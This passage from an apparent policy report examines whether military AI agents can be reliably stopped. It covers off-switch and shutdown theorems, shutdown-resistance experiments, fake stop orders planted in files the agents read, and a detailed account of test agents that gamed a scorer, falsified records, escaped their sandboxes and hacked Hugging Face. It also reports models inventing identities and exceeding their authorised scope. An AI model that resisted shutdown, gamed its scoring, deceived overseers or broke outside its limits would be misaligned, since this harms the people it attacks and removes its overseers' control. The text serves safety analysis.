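Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U, π′ is the derivative of π, and C is the event that the human overrules what the robot would have done alone. The first term grows when the robot is unsure and the human's decisions track what the action is worth. The second is what the robot would lose if the overruling were random. A robot that is certain of the action's worth has σ² = 0, and it defers only to a human who never makes a mistake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and shows that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

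### A strike and a forged stop order

Suppose, in a military version with invented numbers, that a strike is worth +10 if the target is a launcher (probability 0.99) and −100 if it is something else (probability 0.01). Striking at once has an expected value of 9.9 − 1 = 8.9. Deferring to an officer who stops only the bad strikes has an expected value of 9.9, so the agent should ask.

If the enemy fakes a stop order in a fraction q of the good cases, and the agent cannot tell a fake from a real one, deferring is worth 9.9 × (1 − q). This falls below 8.9, the value of ignoring stop orders, once q exceeds 1/9.9, or about 10%. Above that threshold, an agent that maximises its average score ignores all stop orders, including the real one that would have prevented the bad strike. The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions.

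| Assumption | Acting at once | Deferring, no fakes | Share of faked stops above which ignoring them scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8.9 | 9.9 | 10% |
| The officer catches only half the bad strikes | 8.9 | 9.4 | 5% |
| Bad strikes are ten times rarer | 9.89 | 9.99 | 1% |
| A bad strike costs 10,000 instead of 100 | −90.1 | 9.9 | Never |

The third row is uncomfortable for an armed force, because the better an agent gets at choosing targets, the fewer fake orders it takes to make disobeying the better option. The last row is more reassuring, because an agent that knows a mistake could be disastrous should wait for permission however often the enemy interferes. But if governments keep secret that a coastal radar also warns of nuclear attack, the agent won't know how serious a strike on it could be and will value the strike at −100.

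The game covers only one decision, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot with other ways of learning what the human wants might have less reason to wait. The game also assumes that the robot is trying to serve the human, so it describes honest mistakes better than misalignment. Developers do not build language models to make the calculations the game describes. Only experiments can show whether real agents respond to the incentive it identifies.

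### Thornley's theorem and Thorstad's reply

In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) reaches a more pessimistic result by dropping the assumption that the agent is trying to work out what the human wants. He looks for an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems to show how hard it is to meet all three conditions at once.

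In the basic case, the agent can leave the button alone, act to make a press less likely, or act to make one more likely. Thornley assumes six conditions, most of which require the agent's preferences to be consistent. For example, if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it must like A at least as much as C. The most contested condition is that the agent does not care in itself whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens afterwards. Under these conditions, the agent will reliably act to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and to cause one if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed. A navy could face either problem. An agent scored on tankers delivered would want to keep going, while one scored only on avoiding losses might want to be stopped on a quiet day.

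The problem is worse with more patient agents, which will give up more to influence the shutdown button, as Thornley also shows. An armed force that wants an agent to plan campaigns would need a patient one. Suppose the agent brings two tankers a day through the strait and expects a 50% chance that officers will halt it tonight. By giving up three tankers, it could cut that chance to 10%. If it counts only tomorrow's tankers, its expected gain is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8, less than the three it would give up. If it counts the ten days left in the campaign, its expected gain is 0.4 × 20 = 8, so the trade is worthwhile.

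Thorstad argues that neither this theorem nor any experiment yet establishes what he calls catastrophic shutdown difficulty. This is the claim that it is hard to design a competent agent that will stop on request, and won't prevent such requests, when continuing would cause an existential catastrophe such as human extinction.

Thorstad's main objection is that the theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone asks it to stop. His dog, for example, would rather eat whatever it finds on a walk, but drops it when told to. A request to stop is evidence that something may be badly wrong, as in the off-switch game. An agent that cares about people's wishes will also not be indifferent between defying a request and honouring it, so it does not meet the condition the proof depends on. Thornley had argued that it would be difficult to train agents to dislike interfering with the shutdown button.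 Thorstad answers that an agent that sometimes fails to do what people want is very different from one that ignores an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

Thorstad treats the other theoretical arguments in a similar way. Omohundro's argument shows that staying on helps with a given goal, but an agent may have many goals, including human welfare, and a catastrophe would ruin most of them. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent is equally likely to have learned any set of rewards that fits its training, which makes it unlikely to choose shutdown in a new situation with many alternatives. He thinks this ignores how well current models generalise. For example, a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake will not steal an albino one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) makes a related objection to theorems by Turner and colleagues about what most possible goals would favour.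 How an agent would behave under most rearrangements of its values is little evidence of how it will behave with the values it has.

Thorstad is right that the theorems do not show that agents would cause extinction without further assumptions. But a military agent could do catastrophic harm well short of that. An agent that fails to call off a single strike on a nuclear-warning radar could help to start a war, and it might never recognise the situation as catastrophic. His argument about requests is also weaker in wartime. A request to stop is a credible warning only if the agent believes that it came from its own side, and an agent in the strait may be reading text from a channel that the enemy can write to.

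### Thirteen models and a list of maths problems

Both sides argue about an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues. As Thorstad reports it, the researchers gave 13 models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer further problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

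The researchers then told the models to comply with shutdown. Resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When they added that Grok 4 should comply even if this interfered with its task, its resistance was still 67%. Resistance fell to 2% when they told the model that shutdown took priority over any other instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, replied that the models were probably confused about which instruction took priority. When they told three leading models exactly how to comply, the models stopped resisting shutdown. The models still complied when also told they would be wiped and replaced, which is hard to explain if they were trying to survive.

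Thorstad adds that the task involved no serious harm, that philosophers of science warn against broad conclusions from a single study, and that most of the resistance after the first instruction came from one model out of 13. He accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations. In another test, Anthropic's Claude 4 acted to prevent a fictional supervisor from switching it off.

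The DeepMind explanation is convincing for this experiment, but it should not reassure an armed force much. An agent that carries on because it misread its priorities does the same damage as one that carries on to survive. Conflicting instructions are also normal in war. In the strait, an admiral says that the channel must stay open at all costs, and a week later a duty officer says to halt. A developer can instruct the agent that halting takes priority over everything else, which seems to work well on current models, but this also gives an enemy a reason to fake halt orders.

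### 63,000 requests to stop

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, October 2026) tests a wider range of situations. The team took recordings of AI agents at work, cut each one at a chosen point, inserted a request to stop, and asked a model to respond as if the work were its own. They used seven models, 50 tasks or recorded sessions from each of three collections, six wordings of the request and ten cutting points, for a total of 63,000 planned trials.

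Every request in the main test carried a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model could stop, postpone, refuse, or ask the controlling software to check the signature before deciding. Biyani and colleagues counted a response as non-compliant if the model postponed, refused, or kept issuing commands for the task.

| Collection | Non-compliant | Registered a stop | Neither |
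|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing bugs) | 0.8% | 96.8% | 2.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2 (command-line tasks) | 3.6% | 90.3% | 6.0% |
| SWE-chat (real developers' sessions) | 1.4% | 96.7% | 1.9% |

The last column covers responses in which the agent neither registered a stop nor did any work that the scoring rules recognised. Many of these are presumably formatting errors. Such responses may be harmless, but an officer could not tell from them whether the agent had stopped.

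The averages combine very different results. Qwen 3.8 27B, a freely available Chinese model, was non-compliant in 11.7% of trials on the command-line tasks, while GPT-5.6-Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 stayed at or below 0.3% in every setting. In the developers' sessions, Qwen ignored or put off a plain request to stop in 18.2% of trials, but did so in only 1.0% when notified that its task had been cancelled. On the bug-fixing tasks, non-compliance rose from 0.3% when the request came in the first tenth of the recording to 1.2% in the last tenth. On the command-line tasks, it was lowest near the end, so the results do not support a simple rule about how the length of an operation affects compliance.

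Some models did not comply even after checking the signature and confirming that the request was genuine. This happened in 60.8% of the non-compliant responses in the developers' sessions, though some of these cases were probably due to confusion. In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses in those sessions, the model agreed to stop but then chose the option to postpone.

The models gave mostly mundane reasons for not stopping. On the command-line tasks, 38.6% of non-compliant responses called the request suspicious, and 22.0% put the task first. On the bug-fixing tasks, about half gave no reason, and 14.4% said that the work was nearly finished. When Kimi K3 was told to stop because its budget was running out, it took this as a reason to hurry. The stated reason may not be the real cause, but none of the main categories suggests a wish to survive. In most cases on the two benchmarks, the models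 carried on without openly refusing, so an officer who watched only for refusals would miss them.

A small rate of noncompliance matters more with many agents. If each of 100 agents independently had a 1.4% chance of not complying, the chance that at least one kept going would be 1 − 0.986¹⁰⁰, or about 76%. A second order might stop it, but each trial recorded the response to only one order.

The effect on risk also depends on how likely an unstopped failure is to become a catastrophe. In the first section's invented example, the agent was safer than the narrow components as long as c_g, the chance that one of its failures becomes a catastrophe, stayed below 0.015. Suppose that a failure has a 1% chance of becoming a catastrophe if officers halt it in time and a 20% chance if it continues, and that officers always give the order to stop. If a share r of stop orders fails, then c_g = 0.01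 × (1 − r) + 0.20 × r, which reaches 0.015 when r is about 2.6%. The rates for the three collections fall on both sides of 2.6%.

There are good reasons not to apply these rates to war. All the tasks were software work, and the controller never executed the models' commands. Two other AI models judged transcripts from the benchmarks very likely to be tests, with average scores of about 0.95 and 0.98 out of 1, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. The transcripts from developers' sessions scored 0.79, close to ordinary use. The study measured only whether models comply once they receive a request. Thornley's theorem is mainly about agents that act beforehand to prevent the request, so low rates here do little to refute it.

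### Real orders and fake ones

Biyani and colleagues first sent the same six messages as plain text, without signatures. Non-compliance was higher than with signatures for most models, and on the command-line tasks it reached almost half for Qwen. They also hid 32 fake stop requests per model in files and query results that the agents read while working, and counted stopping as a failure.

| Model | Non-compliant, signed requests | Non-compliant, plain text | Stopped by a planted fake |
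|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

The models that were easiest to stop with a legitimate request were often also the easiest to stop with a fake one. Biyani and colleagues conclude that agents that cannot verify who sent a request face a trade-off between ignoring legitimate stop requests and obeying fake ones.

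The trade-off between obeying real halt requests and ignoring fake ones is weaker than the table suggests. Every planted fake used the same wording, an emergency halt from a human overseer. When that wording arrived as a genuine plain-text request, five of the seven models (Kimi, Grok, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT-5.6-Sol) complied every time. Those five stopped for between 5 and 26 of the 32 fakes, so a model can obey such a request through its normal channel and still ignore most copies buried in a file. With only 32 attempts per model, the figures are rough, and a model that stopped for 5 fakes could have a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 33%.

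Fable 5's results suggest that signatures could largely remove the trade-off. It was wary of unsigned requests, obeyed signed ones and was fooled by one fake. But all 63,000 trials with the signature-checking tool used genuine requests, so nobody tested how models with the tool respond to forged ones. It is also unclear whether an agent under pressure would check, since fewer than half of the responses on the command-line tasks included a successful check.

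For an armed force, either kind of error can be fatal. Much of the job of the agent in the strait is to read intercepted messages, ship-tracking data and captured documents, and the enemy writes some of that material. If the agent behaves like Gemini in this test, a sentence in a ship's cargo declaration might halt it during a missile attack. If it behaves like Qwen, its own commander may be unable to halt it. A narrow interception system does not read text, so nobody can stop it with a sentence, although an enemy could try to imitate its control signals, as with any remotely controlled weapon.

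### Jamming, and where to put the switch

Armed forces have authenticated their orders for centuries, and digital signatures are a modern way to do it. Signatures do not help if an enemy steals the key, tricks an officer into sending a genuine order, or jams the radio so that no message arrives.

An agent needs a default for when it hears nothing. In the strike example, suppose the enemy jams a fraction j of all messages. If the agent stops when it hears nothing, deferring is worth 9.9 × (1 − j), as with forged stop orders. If it goes ahead, deferring is worth 9.9 − j, because the only loss comes from bad strikes that the officer would have stopped. With half the messages jammed, the scores are 4.95 and 9.4, so a force that judged its agents by average results would always choose to go ahead. But if a bad strike counts as a loss of 10,000, going ahead is worth 9.9 − 100j, and stopping is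 the better default at any level of jamming. The sensible rule therefore depends on the action. An agent that loses contact can keep defending a convoy against missiles, but it should not carry out a strike ashore. Fixed rules for lost contact are not new. Perimeter treated silence from the high command as one of its conditions for passing on launch authority, and American policy on autonomous weapons includes a rule for lost communications.

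A force can also set up a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on its obedience. An officer could control a narrow switch between the agent and the interceptors, which would cut the connection however the agent interpreted the order. This removes much of the problem if every route from the agent to a weapon passes through the switch. An agent that can also message ships' captains or start other agents has routes around it. The law professor Oren Perez warns in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that stopping such a system at one point may leave it running elsewhere. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or a similar way to halt them in a safe state, but it does not cover military AI.

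A stop button also works only if somebody presses it. Perez recalls a man who got caught in an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without using the marked stop button, and he later died. Perez had two language models classify reports of harm from AI, and they classified about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept as cases where nobody had stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but was missing, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means for one. By contrast, the Patriot crew in 2003 could have held their fire but trusted the software.

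Officers may also hesitate for good reasons. The off-switch game sets the value of being switched off at zero, but halting the agent on the evening of day 21 would leave eighteen tankers at anchor and the navy with two more interceptors than it needs to escort them out. Perez compares such cases to a chemical plant, which operators have to shut down in the right order. In the strait, the equivalent would be a withdrawal plan that the staff had kept up to date since day 1 and could carry out without the agent.

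## Agents that left their assigned task: the July 2026 Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not asked for this and took more than a week to find out. The agents had no weapons, but this is the best-documented case of AI agents pursuing a task by means nobody had authorised. A military agent could depart from its commander's intent in a similar way, and an order to stop would be useful only if somebody knew that the agent had gone wrong.

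### What OpenAI asked the agents to do

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The test, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks. In each, an agent receives a program with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to obtain a secret piece of text, called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, computing environments that were supposed to isolate them from one another and from the internet. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from helping with hacking, to measure their full ability.

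OpenAI let three outside researchers study what the agents did. Two work at METR and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents were clearly instructed to use only the specified flaw, and that they would fail if they got the flag in any other way.

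ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its tasks are impossible under those rules. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI counts 198 tasks that no model has solved. These made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved, since (0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47. Agents were more likely to join these discussions the longer OpenAI allowed them to work.

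### From a request for help to an attack

All the sandboxes fetched software from one shared internal store. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task found it could leave messages there for other agents, and asked them for ideas. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were writing to one another. By 13 July, about 1,200 had used this message board, sending over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

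One agent with a large remaining budget handed out hundreds of assignments to other agents. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work traceable to that agent. The agents developed rules for claiming jobs, pausing shared work and vetoing proposals. After one mistakenly posted under another's name, some began to sign their messages cryptographically, as an army might sign its stop orders. But nobody outside the group vouched for the signers, so a signature proved only that two messages had come from the same agent.

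On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. The next day, agents used flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run their own commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrative access to several groups of machines. They copied private data, including four code repositories. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during this period took part.

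Most of the attack may have ended by accident. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main organisers, stopped running at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, because none had mentioned running out of budget. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, before anyone knew whose they were.

### Ten weeks of warning signs

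OpenAI's staff had seen parts of the problem long before the attack.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | In training runs, agents left notes for one another in the shared store and used a flaw in it to reach the internet | Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI noticed some of the notes and the forbidden internet access |
| 26 June to 4 July | Agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the store | Responders traced an alert on 27 June to the run and advised that there was no need to stop it |
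| 4 to 7 July | The agents' heavy traffic crashed the store | Staff replaced the store, blocked the flaw and resumed testing |
| 8 to 13 July | Agents built a new message board and attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face locked them out |
| 16 to 17 July | | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 to 20 July | Agents gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert led OpenAI to the test, which it stopped, and then to the link with Hugging Face |
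| 23 to 25 July | | OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives |

Eleven days passed between the first message on the new board and the alert that led OpenAI to act. Hugging Face contained the intrusion within about two days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises that OpenAI failed to act on what it already knew. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and says its incident leaders did not grasp the importance of the first message board. On 27 June, people with the power to end the test looked at the evidence and let the test continue. A military headquarters could make the same mistake, because each piece of evidence looked like an ordinary technical fault or a clever trick by a single agent.

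On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around a network restriction during training and contacted a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run ended about two and a half hours later. That response was much faster than the earlier 11 days, but it would still be too slow for an agent that could launch missiles.

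### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues had software sort the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack during its busiest hour. The evidence was each agent's chain of thought, the text that a model writes while working through a problem. Most agents gave several reasons:

- 97 wanted information about the scorer, the program that they expected to mark their work
- 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts
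- 66 wanted shared infrastructure or credentials
- 25 had an assignment from another agent
- 21 wanted to help other agents

Understanding the scorer was the main reason for about 60 of them.

The agents cared about the scorer because they had already found a way to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. They had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and disqualify any flag obtained the wrong way. OpenAI used no such check. An agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the calculated flags, so attacking Hugging Face gained them nothing even by their own standard.

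The transcripts show that the agents often recognised the attack as out of bounds. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Another refused to take part, and one vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access because it considered this manipulative. Between three and six agents considered telling a human, but none did. Early accounts portrayed the agents as more innocent. In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the AI did not know it was hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He may have been right about the lack of destructive intent, since one agent held back from deleting or restarting machines.

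These findings have limits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at 7 to 13 July. The researchers could not run the research model. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, to read most of about 1,300 very long transcripts, and had no time to check carefully how it classified motives. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified while practising ways to fool the scorer. As in the shutdown tests, the reasons a model gives may not be the real ones. But the agents wrote so openly about cheating that the general picture is probably right.

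### Three ways to depart from a commander's intent

An agent can depart from its commander's intent by misreading an order, pursuing a proxy (a number that stands in for what the commander wants), or having an aim of its own.

Suppose the commander in the strait orders the agent to "clear the northern channel", meaning that it should remove the mines. The agent thinks the order is about ships, and sends patrol boats to drive away the neighbour's fishing fleet. People make this kind of mistake too. At Balaclava in 1854, a vague order led the British Light Brigade to charge the wrong Russian guns, and more than 100 men died.

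As an example of a proxy, suppose the navy has 24 tankers to move and scores the agent on the share of convoys that arrive undamaged. If the tankers sail in six convoys of four and missiles hit three ships in different convoys, the score is 50%. If each tanker sails alone and counts as its own convoy, and missiles hit six, the score is 75%, even though twice as many ships are damaged. The agent might send the tankers out alone to raise its score even if it knows the commander wants fewer ships damaged.

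An agent would have an aim of its own if it pursued something that neither its order nor its score called for. For example, an agent trained on thousands of simulated wars in which more sensors nearly always helped might seek access to sensors whether or not it needed them. It could then keep breaking into a neighbouring country's radar network after a ceasefire.

Explaining the order would bring back the fishing fleet, and a better scoring rule would put the tankers back in proper convoys, but neither would stop the agent that collects radars.

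There is little evidence that the agents in the July attack left their task because they misread their instructions. The instructions set out the limits, and the agents discussed those limits at length. They misunderstood how OpenAI would score them, but they knew what it wanted. Some agents may be an exception. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents, so they may have treated assignments on the message board as legitimate instructions. They would then have been mistaken about who could give them orders, which would be a serious fault in a military agent.

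The evidence that the agents were pursuing a proxy is strong. They spent days looking for a way to get a passing score without the skill it was supposed to measure. OpenAI's review of its training helps explain why. The company had in effect been teaching the model that going outside the task would be rewarded. In one case, an agent that had to recreate a piece of software found a way to copy the hidden original, and the training process rewarded it. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems also became more common over one of the training runs that produced the research model.

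It is harder to say whether the agents also had aims of their own. Some took actions that were likely to make them fail their own tasks because the results would help other agents. One still had a very large budget left when others persuaded it to end its run for the sake of an experiment. An agent that cared only about its score would not normally do that. But many of these agents thought they had already lost their chance of success because they had seen a flag they were not supposed to have, so they had little to lose. OpenAI's explanation is that the agents had learned to collaborate in training, where it was useful, and kept doing so where nobody wanted it, which would be a modest aim of their own. Wijk and colleagues found little sign of agents trying to hide from people, as opposed to the scorer and automatic security checks, but their agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether the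 agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks", which fits whether or not they had aims of their own.

The best-known story of a military AI maximizing its score describes events that never happened. At a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated drone that earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missiles. Its operator sometimes forbade a strike, so the drone killed the operator. After its trainers taught it not to do this, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it. News outlets around the world reported this as a real simulation. Hamilton then said he had misspoken and was describing a thought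 experiment, and the Air Force denied ever running such a test. The story illustrates the coffee-robot argument well, but it is not evidence of how any AI system behaves.

### Inside the task and outside it

Narrow software, such as a fuzzer, can also look for security flaws. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of random inputs and records which ones make it crash. If OpenAI had given a fuzzer one of the impossible tasks, the fuzzer would have run until its time was up and found nothing. A fuzzer can miss a real flaw or report a harmless one, but it would not have looked for another company to break into.

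Narrow systems do pursue proxies instead of the goals their designers intended. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. Instead of racing, the program circled a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It outscored human players, but the worst it could do was lose a race. The July agents had the same basic fault, but they could also write code, read a research paper, find passwords and recruit help.

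The attack therefore supports the earlier suspicion that c_g exceeds c_n, but it is weaker evidence about f_g. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that needed a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. That combination may be rare in ordinary office work, but in war, commanders often give orders that turn out to be impossible, operations last for weeks, and an armed force would probably put many agents on one network.

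In the earlier example of the strait, the navy runs out of interceptors on day 26 and can no longer keep the channel open. The narrow interception system would report that it had nothing left to fire. An agent that behaved like those in July would look for another way to keep the channel open. It might break into the neighbour's launch computers, or send false position signals that make a neutral country's ship look like a warship and draw the missiles towards it. Officers who had to approve every strike might not see either action coming, because neither uses the navy's weapons.

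Human staffs also exceed their orders. In 1971 and 1972, American aircraft bombed targets in North Vietnam that the rules did not allow, and crews filed false reports of enemy fire to justify the strikes. The Air Force recalled the responsible general, John Lavelle, although White House recordings released decades later suggest that President Nixon had privately wanted such attacks. The strikes came to light because a sergeant who had to help with the false reports wrote to his senator. In contrast, none of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face told a human.

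There is also evidence that safeguards can help a great deal. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises computer systems outside its task. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous steps in July. OpenAI produced these results itself, and it designed the test after learning what had gone wrong. A military cyber unit would also presumably want a model without the filters that block hacking, which were missing in July too.

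### Astra and the trade-off with persistence

In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published pre-release tests of OpenAI's newer flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, that found similar behaviour. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on out-of-scope targets in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, which had a smaller set of tests. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. Astra sometimes invented identities to deceive developers. In some runs it went ahead although its instructions said that anything not listed was out of scope, reasoning that the action was harmless or that nobody had explicitly forbidden it.

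All the targets were simulated, and the institute had turned off OpenAI's usual safeguards. It also warned that Astra may have realised the test was simulated, so the 29.2% could be higher or lower than the rate in real use. The comparison between models is more informative. The more capable model left its task more than four times as often.

In August UK AISI reported a security incident in which its own agents also went beyond the limits of a test, taking 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these actions, both in a single run, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17. This implies that Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21%) and Sol in 1 of its 35 (about 3%). Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert. According to IT Brief UK, the institute attributed out-of-scope behaviour to an agent persistently pursuing its assigned objective,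 which again suggests that the cause was how the agent pursued its task rather than a separate goal.

Later in September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor that it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope or for telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the original report did not identify them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

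GPT-6.1 Astra had also become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports Jain's view that it is hard to build an agent that pushes through obstacles and stays within its permitted scope. Armed forces would face this trade-off acutely, because they want subordinates who keep going when a plan fails. But commander's intent also relies on subordinates knowing which means are off limits and reporting truthfully what they did, and the model got worse at both.

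### How strong the evidence is

Three tests used in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) can help weigh such findings. The paper applies them to 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. An experiment has construct validity if it really measures the property, so that a supposed test of deception is not just a test of memory. It has content validity if it covers the whole property, and external validity if its result would hold outside the experiment.

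Three of the researchers scored every study as reasonable, cautionary or insufficient on each test, and settled disagreements by majority vote. A single insufficient score makes a study's evidence "speculative". If most scores are cautionary, the evidence is "weakly plausible", or "weakly implausible" if the study found against the property. If most are reasonable, it is "highly" plausible or implausible. The researchers then combined the studies of each property. The last column below adds the 2026 incidents and is not part of their review.

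| Property | Assessments | Rating | What the 2026 incidents add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Agents tried to fool a scorer, and Astra invented identities in simulations |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible | Agents knew they were in a test but were wrong about how it worked |
| Agency | 3 | Weakly plausible | Hundreds of agents ran an operation lasting several days |
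| Reward hacking | 2 | Weakly plausible | Agents attacked a real company in search of a better score |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible | Some agents ended their own runs to help others, which is weak evidence against it |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Agents talked other agents into risky experiments, but this says little about persuading people |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Little |
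| Goal misgeneralisation | 1 | Weakly plausible | Agents carried habits of collaboration from training into a test |

Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in how a system is scored, which roughly corresponds to pursuing a proxy. Goal misgeneralisation means learning a goal that matched the right one in training but differs from it later, even if the scoring was correct. This roughly corresponds to a system having an aim of its own.

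"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence and is not an estimate of probability. Uuk and colleagues also warn that the studies cover models only up to mid-2025, and that one of their categories could change considerably with a different rater. A stricter rater would call six of the eight properties speculative, while a more generous one would call agency and strategic deception highly plausible.

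The most common weakness was external validity, on which no study scored "reasonable". The July attack matters most here, because nobody designed it to provoke misbehaviour and the agents broke into a real company. If raters assessed it as a study of reward hacking, they could reasonably give it a good score for construct validity, since the agents wrote openly about tricking the scorer, and a cautionary one for content validity, because it involved only one kind of task. The overall rating would then depend on external validity. Reward hacking would become highly plausible under the review's rules if raters counted the attack as real-world behaviour, but its rating would not change if they thought the disabled safeguards and impossible tasks made the attack too artificial. An army that planned to use agents with few safeguards on very hard tasks would have good reason to choose the higher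 rating.

Stronger evidence of reward hacking would not by itself show that loss of control is likely. Uuk and colleagues do not combine the eight properties into one estimate, because nobody has a tested model of how they interact. They consider control lost when developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system, and OpenAI came close to that between 8 and 19 July. The incident does not meet the stricter standard, under which control is extremely costly or impossible to regain, because Hugging Face shut the agents out in two days and OpenAI then turned the model off.

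Uuk and colleagues doubt that researchers could responsibly run fully realistic tests of the most dangerous properties, so some of the best evidence may have to come from accidents. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, wrote in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence that the July attack was a major warning shot and might be the last one people get.

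## Agents given weapons: the US Army's ECHOTRIBBLE programme

On 16 July 2026, the day Hugging Face announced that intruders had broken into its servers, a notice on SAM.gov, the US government's contracting website, invited companies to propose software that could move through computer networks on its own and neutralise targets there. The Army's codename for the project is ECHOTRIBBLE. Unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face, an agent built for this project would be following its instructions when it attacked a network.

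Disabling the computers that run an air-defence radar or a power station could count as a use of force, though disabling an office computer rarely would. An agent that disabled radar or power-station computers by itself would have far more weapons access than the Pentagon's planning agents, which only propose targets.

### Five steps of weapons access

Weapons access rises in five steps, according to how much an AI system does before a person has to decide something.

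| Step | What the AI system does | What people still decide | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advising | Proposes plans | Everything that happens | COA-GPT |
| Directing sensors | Chooses where to look | Whether to use force | Sea Hunter |
| Preparing a strike | Finds targets and proposes ways to hit them | Whether to carry out the strike | Agent Network |
| Striking after approval | Carries out an attack that a person has ordered | What to attack | Scout AI's test with drones |
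| Striking without approval | Selects a target and attacks it | Where and when to switch the system on | Harpy |

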